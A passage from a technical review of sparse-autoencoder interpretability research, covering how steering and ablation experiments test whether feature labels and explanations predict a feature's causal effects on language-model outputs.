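The standard check in these experiments flags an answer if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row or repeats a character 21 times in a row. It misses text that repeats the same phrases. When the researchers pushed the three Qwen features up to +500, the check flagged none of the practical answers, but the vocabulary in those answers was only 35% as varied as usual, and all of them failed the stricter test for repeated phrases and variety.

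Another common check for damage measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model. This check can miss repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and flag coherent answers in an unexpected voice. The contemplative answers at +500 were 6.8 times as surprising as normal ones, so they failed a limit that comma-separated word loops passed.

These failures affected the search for more examples. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set a rule in advance for detecting features whose effect changes while the text stays coherent, and applied it to 50 Qwen features. The rule selected one feature, but its steered answers were strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The rule also missed the disclaimer feature, which had prompted the search. Qwen's text had already begun to break down at the steering strengths that changed its voice, so the study gives no estimate of how often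 labels fail in this way. The researchers also chose their thresholds for coherent text by inspection and have not checked them against human ratings.

### Activations the model never produces

Strong steering can create activations that no input would produce. The average strength of the top-ranked Qwen feature was about 12 higher on philosophical answers than on practical ones. If the decoder directions have length 1 in both cases, a push of 500 is about 40 times that difference, although individual tokens can be well above average. The model's output after such a push may be better evidence of how the model fails than of what the feature normally does.

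Weak steering can also mislead. Ronge and colleagues gave a model the opening "My favorite sport is" and steered it with a tennis feature. The unsteered model chose baseball. At a strength of 1 it chose soccer, and at 2 it wrote about tennis. A researcher who stopped at 1 might have concluded that the feature stands for sport in general. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier looked for a safe range by checking which strengths left a model's exam scores intact, but Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature with no effect would also pass this test.

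RAVEL's transplants avoid extreme values because they insert only values that the feature takes on real inputs. The combination may still be unnatural, because it pairs Tokyo's continent with Paris's other attributes.

Even weak steering rarely affects only one feature. Khan and colleagues point out that if two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units of one also adds about 3 units along the other. In their experiments on refusal, features with many close neighbours generally needed less strength to raise the refusal rate. The rank correlation reached −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, but was closer to −0.2 in Llama and disappeared in the deepest layer they tested in Gemma-2-2B. Some of a feature's apparent effect may therefore come from its neighbours. The study did not measure side effects, so it is unclear whether features with many close neighbours are also less selective.

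Comparing a feature with random directions helps separate the feature's own effect from the effect of steering in any direction. But random directions also change the output. In Qwen, matched random directions reduced the variety of the text by a third and changed its subject, though when asked what fascinated it, the model still gave answers such as the philosophy of mathematics. Steering with a feature may change the output relative to the unsteered model but have no more effect than a random direction, so a test needs both comparisons.

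### Judging the steered text

A person or a model still has to judge how the output changed, so the problems of human and automated judgement apply here too. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that AxBench's judge seems to have scored too harshly. With a "cavalry" feature clamped, the model mentioned a horse when explaining the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". With a "Spain" feature clamped, it wrote code containing Spanish text. The judge gave both answers 0 for the concept. Whether a horse counts as cavalry depends on how narrowly the concept is defined, as it does when someone labels the inputs.

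Simpler judges also make errors. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, which found only 57.5% of the real ones. Before counting, they also discarded about 24% of the outputs at layer 20 as broken, so their results describe only the outputs that steering had not broken.

The main problem in measuring selectivity is that a judge like AxBench's rates only one named concept, so it is unlikely to report another. An open question would be more likely to reveal a second meaning. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried this with 12 answers generated with the disclaimer feature at +500, including some about recipes and engines. A language model that was not given the label described them as philosophical contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic", and a second run gave the same description word for word. The descriptions of the unsteered examples had missed this, because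 those examples were all answers to introspective questions. The test covered only one feature, but it is easy to repeat and, unlike a rating of the expected concept, can reveal an effect that nobody predicted.

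## When labels and causal effects disagree

Removing a feature that closely matches a label can leave the output unchanged, and steering a feature that matches one label can change several concepts. A few studies have scored the same units on both label match and causal effect, which makes it possible to check how well the first predicts the second.

### Selective units that the network hardly needed

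In an early test on image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's class selectivity index (how much more strongly it responds to one class of images than to the rest) with the damage from removing the unit. They removed a unit by holding its activation at zero for every test image, and measured the damage by how much the network's test loss rose. They used a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network for ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

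The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.10 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.43, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Selective units were no more important on ImageNet either. The results were similar for mutual information, which is also high for units with information about several classes.

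This measure of importance puts selective units at a disadvantage, because it averages over all classes. Suppose removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 percentage points and affects no other class. Overall accuracy then falls by 2 points if there are ten classes and by 0.02 points if there are 1,000. A unit that detects edges, by contrast, could affect every image.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, describe a study in which Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes but often raised it on others, so overall accuracy hid the losses. The class that lost accuracy was not always the one that activated the unit most, which is a more direct disagreement between label and effect than a small average effect.

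### Units with backups

Leavitt and Morcos also raise a more general objection about redundancy. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may have no effect, even if the network depends on that information. Suppose units A and B are the only ones that fire on dogs. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about the later layers.

| What later layers use | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
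|---|---|---|---|
| B only | no change | network misses dogs | network misses dogs |
| Whichever of A and B is stronger | no change | no change | network misses dogs |
| Neither | no change | no change | no change |

Removing A alone gives the same result in every row, so only the other two tests can show whether A is an unused copy, a backup or irrelevant. As evidence that this matters in practice, Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues, who confirmed that selectivity hardly predicted the effect of removing single units but found that it seemed to help predict the effect of removing many units together.

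To avoid the problem, Leavitt and Morcos changed how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

The average is taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers, excluding the output layer, whose units have to be selective. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it.

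In an 18-layer network trained on small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity (α = −1) lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty (α = −3) lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity about twentyfold while losing about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

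These results answer the objection about redundancy for networks in general. If selective units were essential and only seemed unimportant because they had backups, a network with hardly any selective units should have failed. But the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network doesn't use the selective units it has, because a network that cannot use one method may learn another.

The experiment is also less informative about directions than about units. Training could have spread selectivity over combinations of units, where the penalty would not measure it but an SAE would search for it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The penalty generally lowered this maximum too, but in the last two convolutional layers it stayed about the same, so class-selective directions remained there even though training had removed most class-selective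 units.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, made the comparison for SAE features, and also measured what else each intervention changed. They used a set of grammar rules to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with labels for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
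- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. Because the researchers controlled the rules, they could also make two of these values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often in the SAEs' training data.

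They trained several designs of SAE on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The designs included the standard ReLU SAE, the Top-K SAE, which keeps only the strongest features, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of sentences. They then scored the features with four measures from research on disentanglement. Two of the measures use a table of importances, which records how much a classifier relies on each feature to predict each concept.

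- **Disentanglement** measures whether a feature helps to predict only one concept. Rescale the feature's importances so that they add up to 1, and call them p₁, p₂ and so on. The score is 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. With four concepts, a feature that helps with only one scores 1. A feature that helps equally with two scores 0.5, and one that helps equally with all four scores 0.
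- **Completeness** is the same calculation for one concept across all the features. It is 1 if a single feature does all the predicting and 0 if every feature contributes equally.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of a classifier that can use all the features.
- **Explicitness** measures how simple the classifier can be. It is high if a classifier with little capacity predicts the concept as well as a larger one.

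Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every SAE design, while completeness was low. So most features helped to predict only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. Consistent with this, sparse probes generally needed about ten features before their performance levelled off.

These scores led Mueller and colleagues to expect that steering would be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would probably be because a single feature had too little effect on its own concept, rather than too much effect on others.

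### Steering the same features

For each value of each concept, such as "science", Mueller and colleagues picked the feature whose activation correlated most closely with the label. They then set that same feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, and added back the SAE's copying error. Probes on the model's last layer estimated how far the log-odds of every value had changed. From these changes they computed

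selectivity = |change in the target value| ÷ sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

The sum leaves out other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news or fantasy. That leaves between seven and nine of the eleven values in the sum. A second score, independence, divides the same numerator by the changes that the features for other concepts cause in the target value.

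The table gives the average selectivity. In each cell, the first number is for SAEs trained on data where science and positive sentiment had a correlation of 0.1, and the second is for a correlation of 0.9.

| SAE design | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.36 |

Selectivity has no upper limit, since a feature that changed only its target would have a denominator of zero. A score of 0.33 means the changes in other concepts add up to three times the change in the target, and a score of 0.25 means four times. The ReLU SAEs scored between 0.25 and 0.33 or just below, and the Top-K SAEs scored higher.

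However, the total is spread over about eight values, so at a selectivity of 0.25 each changes on average about half as much as the target. A feature that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, about half the lowest average in the table. The labels were generally right about which concept would rise, but they did not indicate the side effects.

The formula overstates the number of side effects. Steering that makes a sentence more passive also makes it less active, and the sum counts both changes. Averages also hide some good features. The best feature in each setting scored between 0.36 and 1.29, and at 1.29 the side effects add up to about three-quarters of the change in the target.

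A more serious doubt is that some of the side effects may come from the strength of the intervention rather than from the feature, because five times a feature's highest activation is far outside its normal range.

Another possible explanation is that selecting by label gave the wrong feature. Dana Arad and colleagues found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Citing this work, Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on a probe's answer. These features changed the log-odds much more but were slightly less selective.

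### Additive effects

Two features might also disturb each other. To test for this, Mueller and colleagues steered pairs of features separately and together, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. If the features don't interact, then

effect of steering both = effect of steering A + effect of steering B

The sums predicted the combined effects almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint. Features can be disjoint in this sense without each having its own separate job, as an example with invented numbers shows.

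| Feature steered | Change in "science" | Change in "past tense" |
|---|---|---|
| Science feature | +4 | +3 |
| Past-tense feature | +2 | +5 |
| Both | +6 | +8 |

The effects add up exactly, so R² is 1, but the science feature changes the tense almost as much as it changes the domain. R² measures whether one feature alters the effect of another, not how many concepts each feature changes.

If additivity also held for negative and fractional amounts, a researcher could use it to change "science" without changing "past tense". Steering the science feature up and the past-tense feature down by 0.6 times as much would change "science" by 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 and "past tense" by 3 − 3 = 0. A researcher can therefore control two concepts separately even if no single feature affects only one of them, but this correction only works for side effects that somebody has measured.

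### A task whose variables are known

People describe sentences by voice, tense, sentiment and domain, but a language model may not compute with these categories. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, avoids this problem by using a task that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced inside GPT-2 Small. Given text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that the model's solution depends on three variables: the name it should give, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first.

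Makelov and colleagues built a benchmark from labelled sentences. Their feature for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on sentences with that answer minus the average over all sentences. To change the answer to "Alex", they subtracted the Mary feature and added the Alex feature. They counted the edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when given activations from a sentence where Alex was the answer.

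They then made the same edits with SAE features, which they chose in two ways:

- **By label.** Remove the active feature that best matches "Mary" by F1, and add the one that best matches "Alex".
- **By fit.** Change whichever two features bring the activations closest to those of the Alex sentence, whatever their labels.

Both methods used the same SAEs, trained on sentences from this task. Standard SAEs did much worse than the benchmark. Two newer designs, Gated and especially Top-K, came close to it, particularly when Makelov and colleagues chose the features by fit. So labels found features that could change the answer, but the feature that best matched a label was not always the best one for the edit. The comparison somewhat favours choosing by fit, which uses the target activations and picks the best features for each edit separately.

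An accurate edit is not necessarily a selective one. Imagine an SAE with a separate feature for every combination of two names and their order. It could represent each sentence with one active feature, and swapping that feature would change the answer along with everything else. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation an edit removed. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, the share that belongs to feature i is

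weight = fᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − c) ÷ ‖x̂ − c‖²

The weights of the active features add up to 1, so if three features have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the first takes out half of what the SAE represented. The benchmark edits set a standard for how much an edit should need to remove.

Many of the SAE features also had an F1 above 0.8 for some description of the sentence, and the descriptions matched the known roles of the model components where the features occurred. This is encouraging, but the descriptions were allowed to list several names, and Makelov and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

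### Why the two kinds of score come apart

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example of redundancy. Two features always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second, so raising the first alone does not change the output. A probe on the first feature still predicts the output perfectly, which wrongly implies that raising that feature by 1 would raise the output by 1.

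More data of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because the two features never differ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if activations never vary in some direction, no record of activations and outputs can determine what pushing them in that direction would do, or even the sign of the effect, without further assumptions about the network.

A researcher with the model's weights can use the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each activation, to calculate the effect of a small change to an activation. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming a country's language. In one example, chosen after the fact, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the right answers barely changed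 this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

When an ablation had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases across the four models, and probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes scored below 50% because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last token, and many of the features fired only on earlier ones, so some of their failures reflect where a feature fires rather than what it means.

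Redundancy explains why a feature with a good label may have little effect, but not why it would have several effects. The side effects that Mueller and colleagues found more likely come from later layers, all of which can respond to a feature once it fires. Suppose scientific writing uses the passive voice more often than other writing, and the model has learned this association. Steering a feature that stands only for science could then make the text more passive as well. The side effect would come from this learned association, not from a second meaning of the feature.

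The language models had learned from ordinary text, where science and the passive voice may well occur together, even though the generated sentences did not link them. The link need not come from the SAE's training data. When Mueller and colleagues raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment in that data from 0.1 to 0.9, the pattern of side effects stayed much the same, and average selectivity fell in only two of the six comparisons in the table above.

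The side effects could also come from the feature itself. Its decoder direction may include a second concept that its encoder ignores, which absorption can cause. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of toy models with known concepts, points out that a decoder direction can also match a concept that the encoder never fires on. Labels test the encoder and steering mostly tests the decoder, so the two scores would disagree in either case.

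Finally, the measure of behaviour can be wrong. Mueller and colleagues measured the effects with probes on the last layer, not by labelling the sentences the model wrote. The probes were accurate on ordinary activations. But each layer of these models adds its output to a running total, so part of the steered direction can reach the last layer unchanged. If that part overlaps with the direction a probe uses for tense, the probe will register a change in tense even if the model's verbs stay the same. Mueller and colleagues checked some steered text, but their selectivity scores come from the probes.

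### What a disagreement refutes

If a feature matches its label but removing it changes nothing, the model's output did not depend on that feature alone, at least for the inputs and outputs tested. The feature may still represent the concept, and the model may still use the concept through a backup mechanism or use the feature for something else. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, therefore calls a feature causal only for a particular output, and only if its effect is specific and larger than that of matched controls.

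If a feature matches its label but steering it changes several concepts, a researcher cannot use it at that strength to control one concept alone. Before concluding that the feature itself has several meanings, they would also have to rule out that the extra changes came from later layers, an extreme steering strength or the probes.

Labels still have some value as a guide to effects, despite these disagreements. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected 600 SAE features that fired much more often than expected before a particular next token, and tested whether intervening on them affected the prediction of that token more than other predictions. A strong association carried information about specific effects, beyond what features with similar activity would show. Some features failed the causal test, either because they lacked the effect or because the test missed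 it. The test could not be run for 191 of the 600 because their tokens were too rare in the data set aside for it.

An overseer who only reads a feature and never steers with it may not need the feature to affect the output. In the example from Guo and colleagues, the unused copy predicts the output perfectly as long as the two copies agree. But if the copies differed in a new situation, the overseer would be reading the one that has no effect on the output.

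## When explanations and causal effects disagree

If labels predict features' causal effects poorly only because the right concept is missing from the list of labels, explanations written to fit each feature should predict those effects better.

### Confident explanations of neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the explanations that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and its results were discouraging. The test used 300 explanations drawn at random from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, roughly the best 0.6%.

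They first tested when the neurons fire. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fit the explanation. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that fit its explanation (coverage, which the paper calls "precision"), and 50% of the inputs that activated it fit the explanation (purity, which the paper calls "recall"). The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday.

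A high simulation score doesn't rule out such errors, because random excerpts rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. For example, the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" will probably get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on "2000", even though its coverage is only 0.5.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict rule for a neuron. But setting the threshold with a simple probe raised the average F1 only to 0.60. The purity figure is less certain because it depends on how many texts of each kind the test included.

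They then tested whether the neurons affect the output by transplanting their values from one prompt to another, a method some of the same researchers later used in RAVEL. If a neuron represents years, moving its value from "The year after 2000 is" to "The year after 2023 is" should change the second prompt's answer to 2001. They found no task in which a single neuron had such an effect, so they transplanted the values of groups of neurons. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they ranked the neurons by explanation score and transplanted the values of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on.

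On every task except numbers, the neurons with the best explanations did about as well as random ones. Neurons whose activation closely followed the concept did far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect. So the neurons' activations carried information about their effects that the explanations left out. The comparison somewhat favours selecting neurons by activation, because the researchers measured how closely it followed the concept on the test's own inputs.

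### Input features and output features

Even a perfect account of when a feature fires might not predict its effect. A language model's task is to predict the next token, so a useful feature could fire on "New" and promote "York".

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores the two sides separately. Both scores start from the *logit lens*, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest results form the feature's list.

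input score = share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list

output score = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

For the input score, the researchers take the token that activates the feature most in each of 20 to 100 sentences. For the output score, they steer the feature strongly after the opening "In my experience," then find the listed token that the model ranks highest and use its rank and probability. They subtract the same quantity measured without steering, which is usually close to zero. If steering raises a listed token's probability from almost zero to 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

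One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has a list containing forms of "primary". It fires on those words, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Strong steering made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has a list containing forms of "hair", with an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced sentences about hair, including one that described a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess".

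Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. Features in the layers between usually scored low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to promote words that often appear with the word they detect. For example, a feature that detects "contact" made the model write "lenses".

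A low input or output score doesn't show that a feature has several meanings. The "hair" feature could fire only where "hair" is a likely next word, and its input score would still be 0 because the word hasn't appeared yet. Features in early layers affect the output through many later layers, which the logit lens skips. The "primary" feature has a sensible effect, but it changes what the model treats as the previous word instead of promoting "primary" as the next one.

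The division into input and output features may help explain an earlier result. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the detection score, also scored explanations by intervention. It increased each feature's activation from the last token of a prompt onwards, tuning the strength so that the model's output distribution changed by a set amount. According to Arad and colleagues, how accurately the explanations predicted when features fire had a weak negative correlation with the features' causal role.

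### The gain from selecting by output score

An overseer can use the output score to choose features for steering with little computation. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, steering put between 1.1 and 1.4 listed tokens into each generated text, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for all features. Discarding features at random made no difference. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a fairer test because its judge rates whether the answer contains the described concept. The table gives AxBench steering scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. The first, fourth and fifth rows come from Wu and colleagues.

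| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original results. Their own rerun scored higher than the original, and compared with that rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rerun's higher score.

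Selection also changes which concepts the average covers, because each concept in this test has one feature and dropping that feature drops the concept. The selected SAE features are therefore scored on an easier set of concepts than LoRA and prompting, which Wu and colleagues scored on the full set. The result shows that the output score can identify features that steer well, but selecting by that score doesn't provide a working feature for a concept whose own feature fails.

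### Describing what a feature writes

The same idea can improve the explanation itself. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three kinds of evidence that an explainer can use:

- **Activating texts**, as in the standard procedure.
- **Vocabulary projection:** the tokens at the top and bottom of the logit lens. This takes one matrix multiplication and no texts.
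- **Token change:** the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers clamp the feature to a high value on 32 short random prompts.

The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers steer the feature and two random ones, and a judge picks which of the three resulting sets of texts matches the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

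Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, while those based on output tokens usually did better on the output test. For SAE features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to), the judge picked the right texts 49% of the time with the standard descriptions and about 56% of the time with descriptions from vocabulary projection. Combining all three kinds of evidence did best on both tests in nearly every setting.

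These tests are easy to pass. A description that names only one of a feature's two meanings will usually pass the input test, because even a partly correct description can raise the average. To pass the output test, a description only has to fit the feature better than it fits two random features. Passing therefore doesn't show that a feature has only one meaning, in either its inputs or its outputs.

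Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 SAE features whose descriptions had passed both tests and compared, by hand, the description based on activating texts with the one based on output tokens. The two were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description. For another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. The sample left out descriptions that failed a test, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often the two descriptions disagree across a whole SAE.

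One example is a feature that fires mainly in text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Either description alone is misleading, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature when a corpus contains none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as dead because no text in its sample activated them. Using prompts built from the features' output tokens and descriptions, they activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in another part of the model's layers. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token. These prompts are so unlike ordinary text that they may not show what would activate the features in use, but they do show that a feature listed as dead may still have a function.

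### A correlation across 90 SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to test whether SAEs with better explanations also steer better. The SAEs covered every combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five designs and six sparsity levels, with an L0 from about 50 to 820. The researchers gave each SAE a detection score from SAEBench and a steering score from AxBench, each averaged over 100 features.

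They compared the two averages with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of SAEs, this measure checks whether the one with the better explanation score also has the better steering score:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs

Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.30, so the two scores agreed on about 65% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The relationship depended strongly on sparsity.

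| L0 | τ |
|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 |
| about 80 | 0.35 |
| about 160 | 0.18 |
| about 320 | 0.18 |
| about 520 | −0.22 |
| about 820 | −0.05 |

Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, and chance could easily explain every value except the first. The negative values are therefore not good evidence that better explanations make steering worse in dense SAEs. The correlation also differed by SAE design, at 0.32 to 0.42 for four of the designs and −0.20 for Gated SAEs. The explanation score varies with the texts and the explainer, and this noise would make any real relationship look weaker.

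None of these correlations applies directly to a single feature. In the following invented example, each SAE has two features.

| SAE | Feature | Explanation score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A | 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| B | 2 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

SAE A has the higher average on both scores, so τ across the SAEs is 1. But within each SAE, the feature with the better explanation steers worse. An overseer usually has one SAE and must choose among its features, so the relationship within an SAE is what matters. The correlation of 0.30 is mild evidence for preferring one SAE over another, and the evidence is stronger at an L0 of about 50.

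Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature after a neutral opening and measured how much the log-probability of the most likely next token changed. They kept features that caused large changes in either direction, regardless of the concept. This selection raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 across the three models, compared with 0.23–0.29 when selecting by output score. Part of the gain may be luck, because the researchers tried several small groups of features in each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

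After this selection, τ was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations and steering diverge even further for the most effective features. But this τ compares an SAE's explanation score with its *percentage gain* from selection, not with how well the selected features steer. Suppose selection raises SAE A from 0.20 to 0.40 and SAE B from 0.10 to 0.25. A steers better before and after, but its gain is 100% and B's is 150%. An SAE that starts higher has less room for a large percentage gain, which lowers τ. The explanation score is also still based on the SAE's 100 sampled features, not specifically the selected ones. The result therefore shows that a good explanation score doesn't predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection, but leaves open whether the best steering features have good explanations.

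### Four scores for one description

Averages over an SAE also hide why a particular explanation fails. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore give each feature and its description four scores:

- **Clarity** tests whether the description is precise enough to produce activating texts. A language model writes texts from the description, and the score compares the feature's activation on these with its activation on random texts.
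- **Responsiveness** makes the same comparison on natural texts, after a language model has rated whether each contains the concept. It leaves out the unclear cases.
- **Purity** is the average precision on those rated texts, so it falls when the feature fires strongly on texts without the concept.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether steering makes the model write about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 × AUC − 1|. If a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than one without it 80% of the time, the score is 0.6. Faithfulness compares the share of outputs that contain the concept at the best steering strength with the share when the feature is at zero:

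faithfulness = (best share − share at zero) ÷ (1 − share at zero)

If 10% of outputs contain the concept when the feature is set to zero and 40% do at the best steering strength, faithfulness is 0.30 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.33. If steering never raises the share, the score is 0.

The separate scores help show whether the description or the feature is at fault. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". Texts written from that description don't activate the feature, so clarity is low. The texts that do activate it contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. The description is too broad, but the feature may well have one meaning.

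Puri and colleagues also scored published descriptions of neurons in a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and their purity was worse. The team that wrote the descriptions had trained its explainer on those with the best simulation scores. Puri and colleagues think this training favoured clarity and neglected purity. Selecting features by simulation score could therefore produce more mixed ones.

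Improving descriptions of when a feature fires barely changed their faithfulness. Giving the explainer 20 example answers instead of none raised clarity for SAE features from 0.53 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Descriptions based on output tokens had the highest faithfulness (0.29, compared with 0.21 for the researchers' own method) but much lower clarity (0.38, compared with 0.57).

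Neurons had a faithfulness of only 0.01 to 0.03. Part of the gap between neurons and SAE features may come from the method, which multiplies a neuron's current activation but sets an SAE feature to multiples of its highest observed activation. If a neuron is barely active on a text, multiplying its activation changes little. The score also takes the best result from several intervention strengths without checking whether the resulting text still makes sense, and it misses features that suppress a concept.

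None of the four penalizes a description for listing unrelated things, and neither does the detection score. Puri and colleagues deliberately allow a feature to encode several unrelated topics as long as its description covers all of them.

### Different triggers, similar effects

In most of these cases, a feature's effect is weaker or broader than its explanation suggests. Zhang and Wang describe a disagreement they call *feature sharding*, in which two features fire in different contexts but have similar effects. For example, an SAE might have one feature for colour in one kind of context and another for colour elsewhere, both with nearly the same decoder direction.

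The main example is a pair of features from an SAE with 65,536 features for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other fires on possessive forms such as "whose" and "'s". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but on the same token only 7 times. An explainer that saw the activating texts would probably describe them as two different grammatical features. But their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, compared with 0.21 for their encoder directions.

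To compare the effects, Zhang and Wang wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary", and kept the 18 on which neither feature was active at the last token. At that token, they added the same small amount of each feature's decoder direction and measured the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of "aim" as the next word. One feature raised the logit by 0.56 on average and the other by 0.61, which multiplies the odds of "aim" against a token with an unchanged logit by about 1.7 and 1.8. The effects also rose and fell together across the phrases, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. Two control features, which fired about as often as these two but had different decoder directions, raised the logit by 0.47 less on average.

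So the features seem to have two meanings if we judge by when they fire, but one if we judge by their effect. But the evidence about effect covers only one word, which the researchers settled on after exploring, and two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74 would tend to have similar effects anyway. The features might promote different words elsewhere. We could also describe the triggers as one broader category, since "the", "whose" and "'s" can all introduce a noun.

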